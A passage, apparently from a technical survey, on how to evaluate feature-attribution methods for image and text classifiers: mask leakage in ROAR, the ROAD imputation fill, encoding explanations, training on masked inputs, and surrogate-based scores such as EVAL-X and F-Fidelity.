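Rong and colleagues illustrate the leak with a classifier that decides whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on either side, the backgrounds contain no clue to which, and a perfect attribution ranks all the object's pixels highest. The experimenter removes exactly those pixels and retrains the classifier.

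| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Hides the mask completely | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

*The left-or-right example worked out in bits.*

With the grey fill, the mask reveals the side, so the mask information is 1 bit. The image adds nothing further, so the feature information is 0. The grey patch is visible, so the mitigator is also 0. The retrained network learns that grey on the left means "left" and stays fully accurate. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR gives a perfect ranking the worst possible score.

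If the fill matches the background so well that nobody can find it, the mask still reveals the side, but nobody can recover the mask from the image. Someone with only the filled image knows nothing about the class and would learn 1 bit about it from the mask, so the mitigator rises to 1 bit. The outcome falls to 0 bits and accuracy drops to chance, which is the correct score for this attribution.

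In LeRF removal, the leak raises an attribution's score, so even a worthless attribution can get a perfect score. Rong and colleagues describe one that removes pixels from the top of the image first for one class and from the bottom first for the other, so a retrained network can tell the classes apart by the position of the fill.

They also write that the test should estimate only the feature information, but an example suggests that the better target is the outcome under a fill that hides the mask. In this example, an attribution marks one pixel in the left corner when the object is on the left, and one in the right corner when it is on the right. The object stays visible, so the correct value is 1 bit. The feature information is 0 because the mask already determines the class, whereas the outcome under a mask-hiding fill is 1 bit.

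### How much real masks reveal

To test whether the leak matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image-classification network, on CIFAR-10, where it reached about 85% accuracy on full images. They computed masks with eight attribution methods: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each in its plain form and in the three noisy-copy versions from Hooker's study. Then they trained new networks on the masks alone, with no pixel values. The networks trained on masks from SmoothGrad on integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

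A leak also requires that a network can find the mask in the filled image. A small network with three convolutional layers was trained to label each pixel as original or filled. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was the average colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

They conclude from this that pixel values hardly matter to the evaluation, but the experiment doesn't show that. A mask and the remaining pixels can contain the same information, and a mask-only classifier doesn't show which of them a retrained network used. The accuracies after retraining are more informative. With a constant fill, accuracy was 74.94% after removing the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked most important, and 74.95% after removing half. With a less visible fill, accuracy after removing half was 67.52%. The fill thus accounted for about 7 points, and the mask's true contribution may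 be larger, since the second fill doesn't hide the mask completely.

Even without retraining, the outline of a mask can affect the result. A classifier has probably never seen a sunglasses-shaped hole in an image, but a black one looks a lot like sunglasses. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares covering objects with black or grey to layer masking, which applies the mask inside the network. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, the black and grey fills lowered accuracy much less than layer masking did.

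### Filling each pixel from its neighbours

The remedy of Rong and colleagues is a fill that makes the mask hard to find, which they call noisy linear imputation. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted mean of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

The weights add up to one. If the direct neighbours have an average brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Neighbours predict a pixel's value well because nearby pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

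Often some of a removed pixel's neighbours are missing too. Each removed pixel then contributes one equation with several unknowns, and a computer can solve all the equations together quickly because none involves more than nine pixels. A final step adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1), because otherwise a network could learn to spot the filled pixels by checking which ones equal the weighted mean of their neighbours.

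Rong and colleagues then drop the retraining. In their test, remove and debias (ROAD), they fill in the removed pixels this way, run the original model on the resulting images and record its accuracy as the share of removed pixels grows. ROAD therefore scores the model that the attribution explains, unlike ROAR, which scores a retrained one.

### Do the rankings agree?

They judged the fill by whether different versions of the test rank the eight attribution methods alike. At each removal level, they ranked the methods under two versions of the test and computed the rank correlation, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. An appendix adds a third fill from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network fills the gaps and another tries to detect the filled pixels.

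| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: linear | CIFAR-10: GAN | Food-101: constant | Food-101: linear | Food-101: GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
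| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

*Rank correlations between versions of the removal test, from Rong and colleagues.*

On CIFAR-10, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings with a constant fill and mostly agreeing ones with the linear fill. For example, with retraining and a constant fill, SmoothGrad on integrated gradients came last of the four integrated-gradients variants in MoRF and first in LeRF, as one would expect of masks that leak a lot. With the linear fill, it came first in both orders.

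Agreement in the second row rose almost as much, from 0.01 to 0.58, but leakage through retraining can't explain that rise, because the model never trained on masked images and couldn't have learned which mask shape goes with which class. A more likely reason is that linearly filled images are closer to the images the model was trained on. With a tenth of the pixels removed in SmoothGrad's order, the original model's accuracy was 44.06% with the constant fill and 67.66% with the linear fill. A network retrained on linearly filled images did only slightly better, at 69.72%.

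*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) supports this reading for models that are not retrained. For 40 ways of removing image regions, it measured how fast a model stops predicting the original class when regions are removed in random order. Removal methods with similar speeds also tended to rank attributions similarly. So the two removal orders can disagree because a fill disrupts the model, whether or not its outline reveals anything.

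The last two rows support skipping retraining. On CIFAR-10, the linear fill raised the agreement between tests with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 in MoRF and from 0.09 to 0.94 in LeRF. Skipping retraining also saves time. On the same machine, evaluating integrated gradients took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33.3 seconds with ROAD. The paper's table gives ROAD's time as 0.9% of ordinary ROAR's. Its text gives 0.7%, which fits a comparison with the 4,686 seconds that evaluation took with retraining on linearly filled images.

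On Food-101, which has larger photographs, rankings with and without retraining still agreed well (0.81 in both orders). But the rankings from ROAD's two removal orders had a correlation of −0.03, lower than the 0.32 for a constant fill. Rong and colleagues explain that the curves lie so close together that small differences change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement between the orders may not be desirable, since a method might be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels. Both points are reasonable, but if the curves are that close, ROAD can't separate the methods well on this data set.

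Agreement on rankings also doesn't mean that the original model classifies the filled images accurately. When 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images were removed in SmoothGrad's order and linearly filled, the original model's accuracy was 24.55%, while a retrained network's was 60.37%. Much of the original model's drop in accuracy must therefore come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. ROAD scores are safer for comparing methods than for judging how much evidence is left, and they are safest when few pixels are missing.

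### Where a smooth fill fails

Large removed regions are the main difficulty. Since every filled pixel is close to the mean of its neighbours, the fill in a large gap changes smoothly from one edge to the other, with no texture except the added noise. The missing texture is hard to notice in a gap one or two pixels wide, but removing a bird from a photograph of foliage leaves a smooth, bird-shaped blur, and a network can learn that outline much as it would learn the outline of a grey patch.

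Rong and colleagues tested whether the fill hides masks by checking if a network could spot filled pixels. They removed pixels at random positions, where interpolation works best, so their evidence doesn't cover the compact regions that many attributions select.

When the removed pixels are scattered, the fill has the opposite fault of restoring much of what the experimenter took out. It therefore can't be expected to remove the advantage that Song and colleagues found for compact masks under ROAR, and might increase it. A linear fill can also restore part of the object. If the attribution misses the bird's rim, the rim stays in the image and the equations spread its colour inwards across the gap.

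A generative fill handles large gaps better in principle, and the GAN did hide the mask best in the random-pixel check. But on CIFAR-10, the two removal orders agreed less with the GAN fill than with the linear one (0.32 against 0.61 with retraining, and −0.07 against 0.58 without). If leakage were the main cause of disagreement, the fill that hides masks best should have produced the most agreement. Rong and colleagues report that the GAN added details that weren't in the original images, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. Blücher and colleagues describe a similar risk, that natural-looking fills in general can bias the model towards another class. Rong and colleagues recommend the linear fill, partly because a GAN needs its own training and tuning.

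Researchers still use ROAD to check for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applies it to three ImageNet classifiers. In MoRF order, the paper's new method scored best on one classifier and trailed a rival by about 0.001 to 0.003 on the other two. Scores varied by up to 0.003 between random seeds, so those two results are practically ties.

### Leaks that don't need an outline

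The choice of features in a mask can also give away the class, even when the features have no spatial arrangement. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls an explanation "encoding" if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label even when the values of those features are already known.

One example is a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia by pointing to the patient's height, and diagnoses of a cold by pointing to hair colour. Neither feature is relevant to the illness, but anyone who sees which one the method selected knows the diagnosis. Networks trained to produce explanations can learn such a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, for noise-free classification, selecting a single feature is enough to encode the class if there are at least as many features as classes.

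Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give an encoding explanation its best possible score. In their construction, three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips. When $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and when $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. The explanation selects $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second, but never $c$. Once ROAR removes the selected input, the other two don't help predict the label, so accuracy falls to chance.

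Yet the explanation leaves out $c$, which also helps predict the label. Someone who sees only the value of $a$ can predict the label 70% of the time, but this rises to 90% if they also know that the explanation selected $a$, because they can then infer that $c$ is 1. A less visible fill wouldn't help, because ROAR's result here doesn't depend on a network extracting information from the mask. The removed input was the informative one, and the test cannot penalise the explanation for omitting $c$.

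In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) looked for encoding in standard attribution methods, using data simple enough to work out what each input reveals. Their labels follow from logical formulas built from AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true), and each example also contains irrelevant inputs. They tested 12 attribution methods on small convolutional networks and transformers, focusing on networks that had reached perfect test accuracy. They then masked all inputs except those that scored above a threshold, and retrained.

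Suppose the label is the XOR of $p$ and $q$, and $r$ is irrelevant. With $q$ masked, $p$ alone gives no information about the label. But if the attribution gives $r$ a high score only when the label is true, the retrained network receives $p$ and $r$ when the label is true and only $p$ when it is false. The network can then predict the label perfectly from whether $r$ is masked, even though neither the value of $p$ nor the value of $r$ reveals it.

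The retrained networks were more accurate than the kept inputs logically allowed. Some of that advantage came from how often each answer occurs, since an AND with hidden inputs is more often false than true. Correcting for this removed the average advantage for formulas with AND or OR at the top, but a large one remained for XOR. Schwenke and Atzmueller also found pairs of examples whose relevant inputs were identical after masking, yet the retrained network put them into different classes, each matching the original model's answer. Lucky guesses could have produced some of these pairs, but they can't easily explain the average accuracy on XOR.

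On simpler data, integrated gradients and a few other methods rarely encoded the class in this way. On the most complex XOR data, every method did. Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that the order of the scores can contain class information in a form more complex than an outline, though they don't know why. The cause might be the attribution methods, the networks, or squeezing too much information into one score per input. The data are artificial, so they don't show how often this happens with photographs or text, but they do show that hiding outlines doesn't always solve the problem. Nothing like interpolation is possible here, because the inputs are independent and can't predict one another.

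### Choosing masks without looking at the image

One way to avoid the leak is to change what the mask removes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a backdoor in a model, so that a trigger pattern makes it predict a chosen class. The test then replaces the pixels an attribution marks with those of the clean image, which restores real content instead of covering it up. The paper argues that this leaks negligible information about the chosen class. However, the test only works on models in which an experimenter has planted a backdoor.

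Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, instead choose the masks independently of the image and its class. Their proof takes one line. If the class has no influence on the mask, then $H(M \mid C) = H(M)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about the mask in bits, and so

$$I(M;C) = H(M) - H(M \mid C) = 0.$$

A mask chosen independently of the image carries no information about the answer, whatever the fill looks like. Masks that follow the outlines of objects don't meet this condition, and neither do masks that remove the pixels an attribution ranks highest, because both depend on the image. Hesse and colleagues therefore delete one square patch of a fixed grid at a time and check whether the attribution predicts which deletions lower the model's output most. These masks are the same for every attribution method, so a single model trained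 to handle them can be used for all the comparisons.

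## Training the model itself on randomly masked inputs

Developers can include randomly masked inputs when training the model that people will use, so that it learns to handle masks. They can then run removal tests directly on that model.

### Masked copies under the same label

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, which doubles the batch. The copy has the same label as the original.

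In their one-word sentiment example, the ordinary model's output for a lone MASK token depended largely on the random seed. If training includes masked copies, MASK is labelled "negative" as often as negative words occur in the dictionary. In an invented example where this is 60% of the time, training moves the output for MASK towards 0.60 whatever the seed. If the model outputs 0.97 for "dreadful", the word then scores about 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 in every run.

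Each masked input keeps its original label, even when the remaining words don't support it. For example, "a dreadful film" is still labeled "negative" when the mask hides "dreadful". Hase and colleagues argue that the model can see where words are missing and can learn to predict from the rest. Many texts with different labels look the same once masked. If 55% of the texts that read "a MASK film" are positive, the model's best output is a 0.55 probability of "positive". In the ideal case this equals the average $v(S)$ defined earlier, and doesn't require generating the missing words.

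But the model also learns to predict from whatever words are left. Suppose 70% of reviews containing the word "documentary" are positive. In a full review the word hardly matters, because the reviewer states a verdict. When a mask hides the verdict, "documentary" is the best clue available, so the model learns to use it. A removal test may then take out exactly the words behind the original prediction, and the output may still stay fairly high because the model has switched to a clue it hadn't needed before. The attribution gets a lower score even though it is correct, much as it does when features are redundant in ROAR.

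Training on randomly masked inputs lowered test accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points across six text data sets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on questions about clinical trials, while accuracy on a fact-checking set rose by 0.06 points. These figures compare the best of ten training runs for each version of the model, with 95% margins of 0.7 to 3.1 points. The individual differences are therefore uncertain, although accuracy fell on five of the six data sets.

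### Five ways of removing a word

To find out which removal method disturbs a model least, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers built on two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The classifiers judged either sentence pairs (the SNLI data set) or the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since every method removed the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the method.

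The five methods were blocking attention to the removed tokens, replacing them with MASK tokens, deleting them, setting their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network) to zero, and marginalising over them. Marginalising means having a language model propose words for the gaps and averaging the classifier's predictions over the proposals.

With ordinary training, MASK tokens and blocking attention worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 points. Zero embeddings did up to 10.45 points worse than MASK tokens, and marginalising regularly trailed the best method by more than 10 points.

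The result for marginalising is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method is slow and was given only one random mask per text. For the other four methods, each prediction was a majority vote over ten random masks of the same text. With 80% of the tokens removed, a given token has a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, chance of surviving in at least one of ten masks. The ten votes together therefore draw on most of the text, while a single mask leaves a fifth of it. Some of the gap must come from this difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

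Counterfactual Training made the choice of removal method matter much less. Hase and colleagues tested it with BERT on the sentence pairs, using every method except marginalising. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the four methods almost vanished. The only significant difference they still found was 2.23 points, between blocking attention and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens removed. This supports Hooker's point that a fill is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it as uninformative.

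The training masks match the sufficiency test better than the comprehensiveness test. A sufficiency test keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens, as the masked copies do. The comprehensiveness test of Hase and colleagues keeps 50%, 80%, 90% or 95%, and the masked copies include only the 50% level. The model trains on complete texts and on heavily masked ones, but never on texts with only a few words missing.

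### Masking any share of a text

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* covers the missing range with a different schedule, called masked fine-tuning. Half of each batch stays unmasked. For every text in the other half, the procedure draws a masking rate $r$ uniformly between 0 and 100%, then masks each token with probability $r$. In a text of $T$ tokens, the chance of masking exactly $k$ of them is

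$$\int_0^1 \binom{T}{k} r^k (1-r)^{T-k}\, dr = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

so every number of masked tokens, from none to all, is equally likely.

Training starts with RoBERTa, a model pretrained to predict masked words. Pretraining for such models usually masks only 12% or 15% of the words, and ordinary fine-tuning for a task can erase what they learned about the MASK token.

The experiments covered 16 data sets, including film reviews, paraphrases, questions about short stories and diagnoses from medical records, with two sizes of RoBERTa and five runs each. On average, accuracy on unmasked text was no lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. When the whole batch was masked, accuracy fell and training often failed to converge, so the unmasked half is necessary. Even with half the batch unmasked, the larger model failed to converge in up to three of five runs on two artificial question-answering sets,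 and the reported average excludes the failed runs. Training also took roughly twice as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning.

A simple check is to mask every token. Only the length of the text remains, so a model should do about as well as one that always gives the most common answer. Models with masked fine-tuning reached this baseline, while ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse.

### Testing whether masked inputs are unfamiliar

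When only some words are masked, the expected accuracy is unknown, because removing words also removes evidence. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* therefore tests the network's internal activity rather than its accuracy. It uses MaSF, a statistical test that other researchers developed for images and that is named after its three steps: maximum, Simes and Fisher.

To record what activity is normal, MaSF first runs the model on validation texts masked at random, as in training. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers. For each position in the list, MaSF takes the largest value over all the tokens in a text and records how these maxima vary between texts.

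The experimenter then runs the model on a new text. For each maximum, MaSF finds the share $F$ of recorded values that are smaller than it and computes $p = \min(F, 1-F)$. A maximum that is larger or smaller than 99% of the recorded values gets a p-value of 0.01.

Each layer now has hundreds of p-values, and some will be tiny by chance. Simes's method combines them in a way that allows for this. It sorts the $N$ values from smallest to largest and computes

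$$\min_i \; \frac{N}{i}\, p_{(i)}.$$

For the four values 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60, the candidates are 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.60, so the result is the smallest, 0.04. The original 0.01 counts for less because it was the lowest of four values. Fisher's method then combines the layers by computing $-2\sum \ln p$, which grows large when several layers look unusual. After both steps, MaSF compares the result with the results for the validation texts, which turns it back into a p-value without assuming a particular distribution. Finally, Simes's method combines the p-values for all the test texts into one. If that p-value is below 0.05, the paper treats the masked test set as out-of-distribution.

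The paper applied this test to the masks that each attribution method produced, since those masks might still be out of distribution for a model that handles random ones. Only the models fine-tuned on masked inputs passed consistently.

Passing the MaSF test doesn't prove that the inputs are in-distribution. The test assumes that they are and measures how surprising the network's activity would be under that assumption. A small p-value is a reason to reject the assumption, but a large one only means that this test found nothing surprising. For example, six heads in ten tosses are consistent with a fair coin and also with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. MaSF also uses only the largest value in each position, so it can't detect changes that leave those values unchanged.

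Two results show that the p-values can be hard to interpret. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the test didn't clearly reject even the ordinarily fine-tuned model. The paper suggests that the training set of 7,542 examples may have been too small to make the model forget the MASK token. That may be right, but a test too weak to detect the difference would give the same result. On a few other data sets, MaSF rejected fully masked texts although the model's accuracy on them was normal. This is probably because MaSF's record of normal activity includes few such texts. By the formula above, a random mask covers all of a 99-token text only once in 100 draws.

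### Which attributions scored best

To score an attribution method, the paper uses Recursive ROAR without the retraining, again masking a tenth of the tokens at each step. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. A relative version divides this area by the area for a ranking that immediately reduces accuracy to its level when all tokens are masked.

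| Attribution | Area | Relative area | Relative area, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | −12.2 | not tested |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 105.6 | not tested |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171.3 | not tested |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 187.3 | not tested |

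*Faithfulness scores in per cent on SST-2 for the smaller RoBERTa (higher is better), from Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models.*

The relative area can exceed 100% because a signed attribution separates words that support the prediction from words that count against it. Masking only the supporting words can make the model give the opposite answer, which lowers its accuracy below its accuracy on a blank text.

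The two best methods both use masking, and their success is unsurprising. Leave-one-out applies the test's own operation to one token at a time, masking it and measuring the change in output. Beam search optimises the test's score directly, building a removal order step by step and keeping the ten best partial orders at each step.

The paper argues that masked fine-tuning makes such attributions more faithful because the model is now familiar with the masked texts they rely on. That is plausible, but no experiment compares the attributions with and without the training. The paper leaves out the ordinary model on the grounds that its scores would be invalid. The scores are higher than under Recursive ROAR, but this doesn't establish the claim either, because they come from a different model and a test without the leak.

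The saving in time is clearer. On one GPU, fine-tuning the smaller model on SST-2 took 1 hour and 19 minutes, and the faithfulness evaluation took about a minute, not counting the time to compute the attributions. By contrast, Recursive ROAR needs ten rounds of training for each attribution method.

### Masking pixels during training

Images need more varied masks than text, because an attribution may select scattered pixels or a compact region. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) uses both kinds of mask, perturbing about half of the training batches. For ImageNet and Food-101, it zeroes up to 30% of pixels, at a rate drawn for each perturbed batch, and also places zero-filled squares up to 10 pixels wide at random positions. Brocki and Chung chose these settings by trial and don't claim they are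 the best.

Accuracy fell more than it did for text. It dropped 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on ImageNet (from 76.2% to 74.7%) and 2.0 on Food-101 (from 83.5% to 81.5%).

Brocki and Chung removed pixels in two orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), and measured the area between the two curves of the network's raw class score. A larger area is better. They compared signed attributions with unsigned ones, which rank pixels only by the absolute value of their scores.

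| Attribution | Ordinary training | With masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

*Area between the two removal curves on Food-101 (higher is better), from Brocki and Chung.*

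Two of the three signed methods came last with ordinary training, but all three scored more than twice as high as any unsigned method when training included masked images. The LeRF curves suggest why. LeRF order starts by removing the pixels that a signed attribution marks as counting against the class, which should raise the class score. The score did rise before falling in the network trained with masked images, but it fell immediately in the ordinary network. Brocki and Chung attribute the immediate fall to the holes left by removed pixels, which they say disturbed the network enough to hide the effect.

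This fits the evidence from Cai and colleagues that negative scores contain real information. But each network has its own attributions, so the training may have improved the attributions as well as the test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* mentions earlier work on images in which gradient-based attributions behaved better on robust networks. The scores in the left column may therefore be low partly because the attributions there are less faithful.

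### Random masks and the masks attributions choose

A random mask rarely resembles one that an attribution produces. Suppose that five words in a 50-word review express the reviewer's opinion. A mask based on a good attribution removes exactly those five, which a random five-word mask would do about once in 2.1 million draws. The model can generalise from similar masks, so it doesn't need to have seen that exact one, but a review with every opinion removed is still unusual for a model trained on random gaps.

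The shape of the training masks matters, as Brocki and Chung's comparison with random erasing shows. This older technique covers one random rectangle in a training image. It didn't reduce accuracy on Food-101, but it didn't help with the removal test either. When the test removed individual pixels in LeRF order, the class score still fell immediately, as it did in the ordinary network.

Hase and colleagues write that training on the masks that attributions produce would match training and test exactly, but could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. They tried a version that needed less computation, using real explanations only in the last epoch. The explanations could change with every update to the model, and the resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models, which suggested that this training had less effect than training on random masks.

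Matching the training masks exactly to the test masks would bring back the leak that affects ROAR, even if it took little compute, because masks from an attribution, unlike random masks, often depend on the class. As long as the test uses masks chosen by an attribution, developers must accept either some mismatch or some risk of leakage.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues avoid this choice with their fixed-grid test, which they call the in-domain single-deletion score. Each image has 16 patches. For image $n$ and patch $m$, the drop in the raw class score is

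$$d_{n,m} = f(x_n) - f\big(x_n^{(m)}\big),$$

where $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch. They add up the attribution inside each patch to get $a_{n,m}$ and compare the two rankings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big((a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,16}),\,(d_{n,1},\dots,d_{n,16})\big).$$

Here $r$ is the rank correlation. For example, if four patches have drops of 5, 2, 1 and 0 and attributions of 8, 1, 3 and 0, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two patches, and $r$ is 0.8.

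The model is fine-tuned for 30 epochs with one random patch deleted from half of the images, which takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50. The test uses the same mixture of intact images and images with one missing patch, so the masks in training and testing match exactly.

After fine-tuning, ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%, and none of the models reported lost more than 0.67 points. When the experimenters deleted the patch whose removal lowered accuracy most, ResNet-50 scored 53.97%, up from 41.94% before fine-tuning.

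Fine-tuning changed which attribution method scored highest. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM led with 0.342, ahead of a variant of integrated gradients with 0.261. After fine-tuning, that variant led with 0.255 and Grad-CAM scored 0.236. The full rankings stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Ignoring the signs of the integrated-gradients variant lowered its score by 0.052 before fine-tuning and by 0.130 after, which agrees with Brocki and Chung's finding that signs matter more once a model has been trained on masked inputs.

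As with the removal methods for text, the choice of fill made little difference after training. Rankings using random noise and blur correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking using the standard zero fill. Rankings from five fine-tuning seeds had correlations of at least 0.996. This suggests that the fine-tuning seed has little influence, but all five runs began from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show how much the original training run matters.

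The exact match makes the test narrower. The test doesn't measure how accurate the attribution is within a patch, and it deletes only one patch at a time. If a photograph shows two herons and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one may cause almost no drop. An attribution that marks both birds then scores little for either. Finer grids don't currently help much, because with 64 patches most methods score between 0 and 0.06, which is too close together to distinguish them well.

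### Whether the training changes the model

A model trained on masked inputs may rely on different evidence from one trained without them. In the earlier example of letters to a shop, a classifier trained on many letters with "refund" masked is more likely to learn to use "money back" as well.

Hesse and colleagues checked for such changes by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Confidence in the target class differed by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, compared with 0.133 between the two original networks. Grad-CAM heatmaps differed by 0.047 and 0.039, compared with 0.193 between the original networks. The changes from fine-tuning are small by comparison, but the difference between two architectures is a lenient standard. A stricter one would be a second ResNet-50 fine-tuned for equally long on intact images. The fine-tuning images were also missing at most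 one patch in 16, so the result doesn't carry over to models trained with most of the input masked.

For text, the evidence is indirect. The 24-point fall in comprehensiveness after Counterfactual Training was on BoolQ, from 55.78 to 31.62, for a method that tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues explain such falls by noting that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. But a model that had learned to use backup clues would also lose less confidence when the main ones were removed, so comprehensiveness alone can't separate the two explanations.

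Sufficiency helps to distinguish these explanations. Backup clues should make a fragment of text more convincing to the model, but the opposite happened on the sentence pairs. With the best fragments found by the same random method, the ordinary model was slightly more confident than with the full text (a score of −1.54), while the retrained model lost 15.38 points of confidence. This favours Hase and colleagues' explanation, at least on this data set. On the other data sets, sufficiency changed by less than five points, and on BoolQ it improved slightly.

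A change in what the model relies on doesn't make the score wrong if the developers deploy the model they trained on masks, because the attribution, the removal test and the predictions all come from the same network. The developers have to choose this training before deployment, which *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* counts as a significant limitation. An auditor who receives a lender's finished credit model can't change how it was trained. Fine-tuning it would produce a second model, while the lender's decisions would still come from the original.

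## Scoring with a fine-tuned copy or a corrected output

The auditor with the lender's finished credit model still has two options. She can train a second model to handle masked inputs and run the removal test on it as a surrogate for the lender's model. Or she can keep the original weights and change how the model processes a masked input or how she interprets its output.

### One surrogate for all explanations

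EVAL-X, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduced in 2021, is a surrogate for scoring explanations that select a set of features. For every training example it draws a new mask that keeps each feature with probability one half. The surrogate $q$ learns to predict the label $y$ from the set $S$ of features that stay, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\log q(y \mid x_S)\right].$$

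The masks don't depend on the example, so they carry no information about its class. The best possible $q$ therefore outputs how common each label is among examples that agree with $x$ on $S$. To score an explanation, the experimenter gives the surrogate only the selected features and measures how well it predicts.

This detects crude encoding, like the explanation that points to height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold. EVAL-X received height equally often with both illnesses during training, so its predictions from height alone are little better than the overall frequency of each illness, and the explanation scores close to chance.

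The three-coin-flip example from Puli and colleagues is a harder case. The explanation selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but leaves out $c$. Given $a$ alone, an ideal surrogate assigns probability 0.70 to the label that matches $a$. On the inputs where the explanation selects $a$, that label is correct 90% of the time. Seeing $c$ as well would not make the surrogate more accurate on these inputs, so accuracy does not penalize the explanation for leaving it out.

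The omission does lower the average log-probability of the correct label, which is −0.44 for this explanation and −0.33 for one that adds $c$. But an explanation that always selects $a$, and so encodes nothing, scores only −0.61. EVAL-X therefore ranks the complete explanation first but can still rank an encoding explanation above one that encodes nothing.

If each of 1,000 features is kept with probability one half, nearly every training mask keeps between 450 and 550 of them. An explanation that selects 20 features then gives the surrogate an input unlike any it was trained on, which is the problem the surrogate was meant to solve. The masking schedule in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* would avoid this because it makes every number of masked tokens equally likely.

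A surrogate trained on labels also measures how informative the features are about the label, regardless of how the explained model uses them. Training the surrogate on the explained model's outputs would make the score reflect that model more closely, but two models can produce the same outputs while using the features differently.

### F-Fidelity and its cap

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the explained model on inputs with randomly selected features removed, up to a share $\beta$, which they set at 10%. They also limit how much the test may remove. Because the random selection doesn't depend on the attributions, the same copy can be used to score all of them.

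Their starting point is plain fidelity, which resembles comprehensiveness and sufficiency but uses accuracy instead of confidence. Let $A$ be the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and $R$ the $s$ top-ranked features of each input:

$$\text{Fid}^+ = A(x) - A(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = A(x) - A(R).$$

A good attribution has a high $\text{Fid}^+$ and a low $\text{Fid}^-$. In an earlier method for graph data, R-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues had replaced complete removal by partial removal. For $\text{Fid}^+$ it takes out a random share $\alpha$ of the top $s$ features, and for $\text{Fid}^-$ a random share of the others. F-Fidelity keeps this and adds a cap. With $n$ features in the input, the shares become

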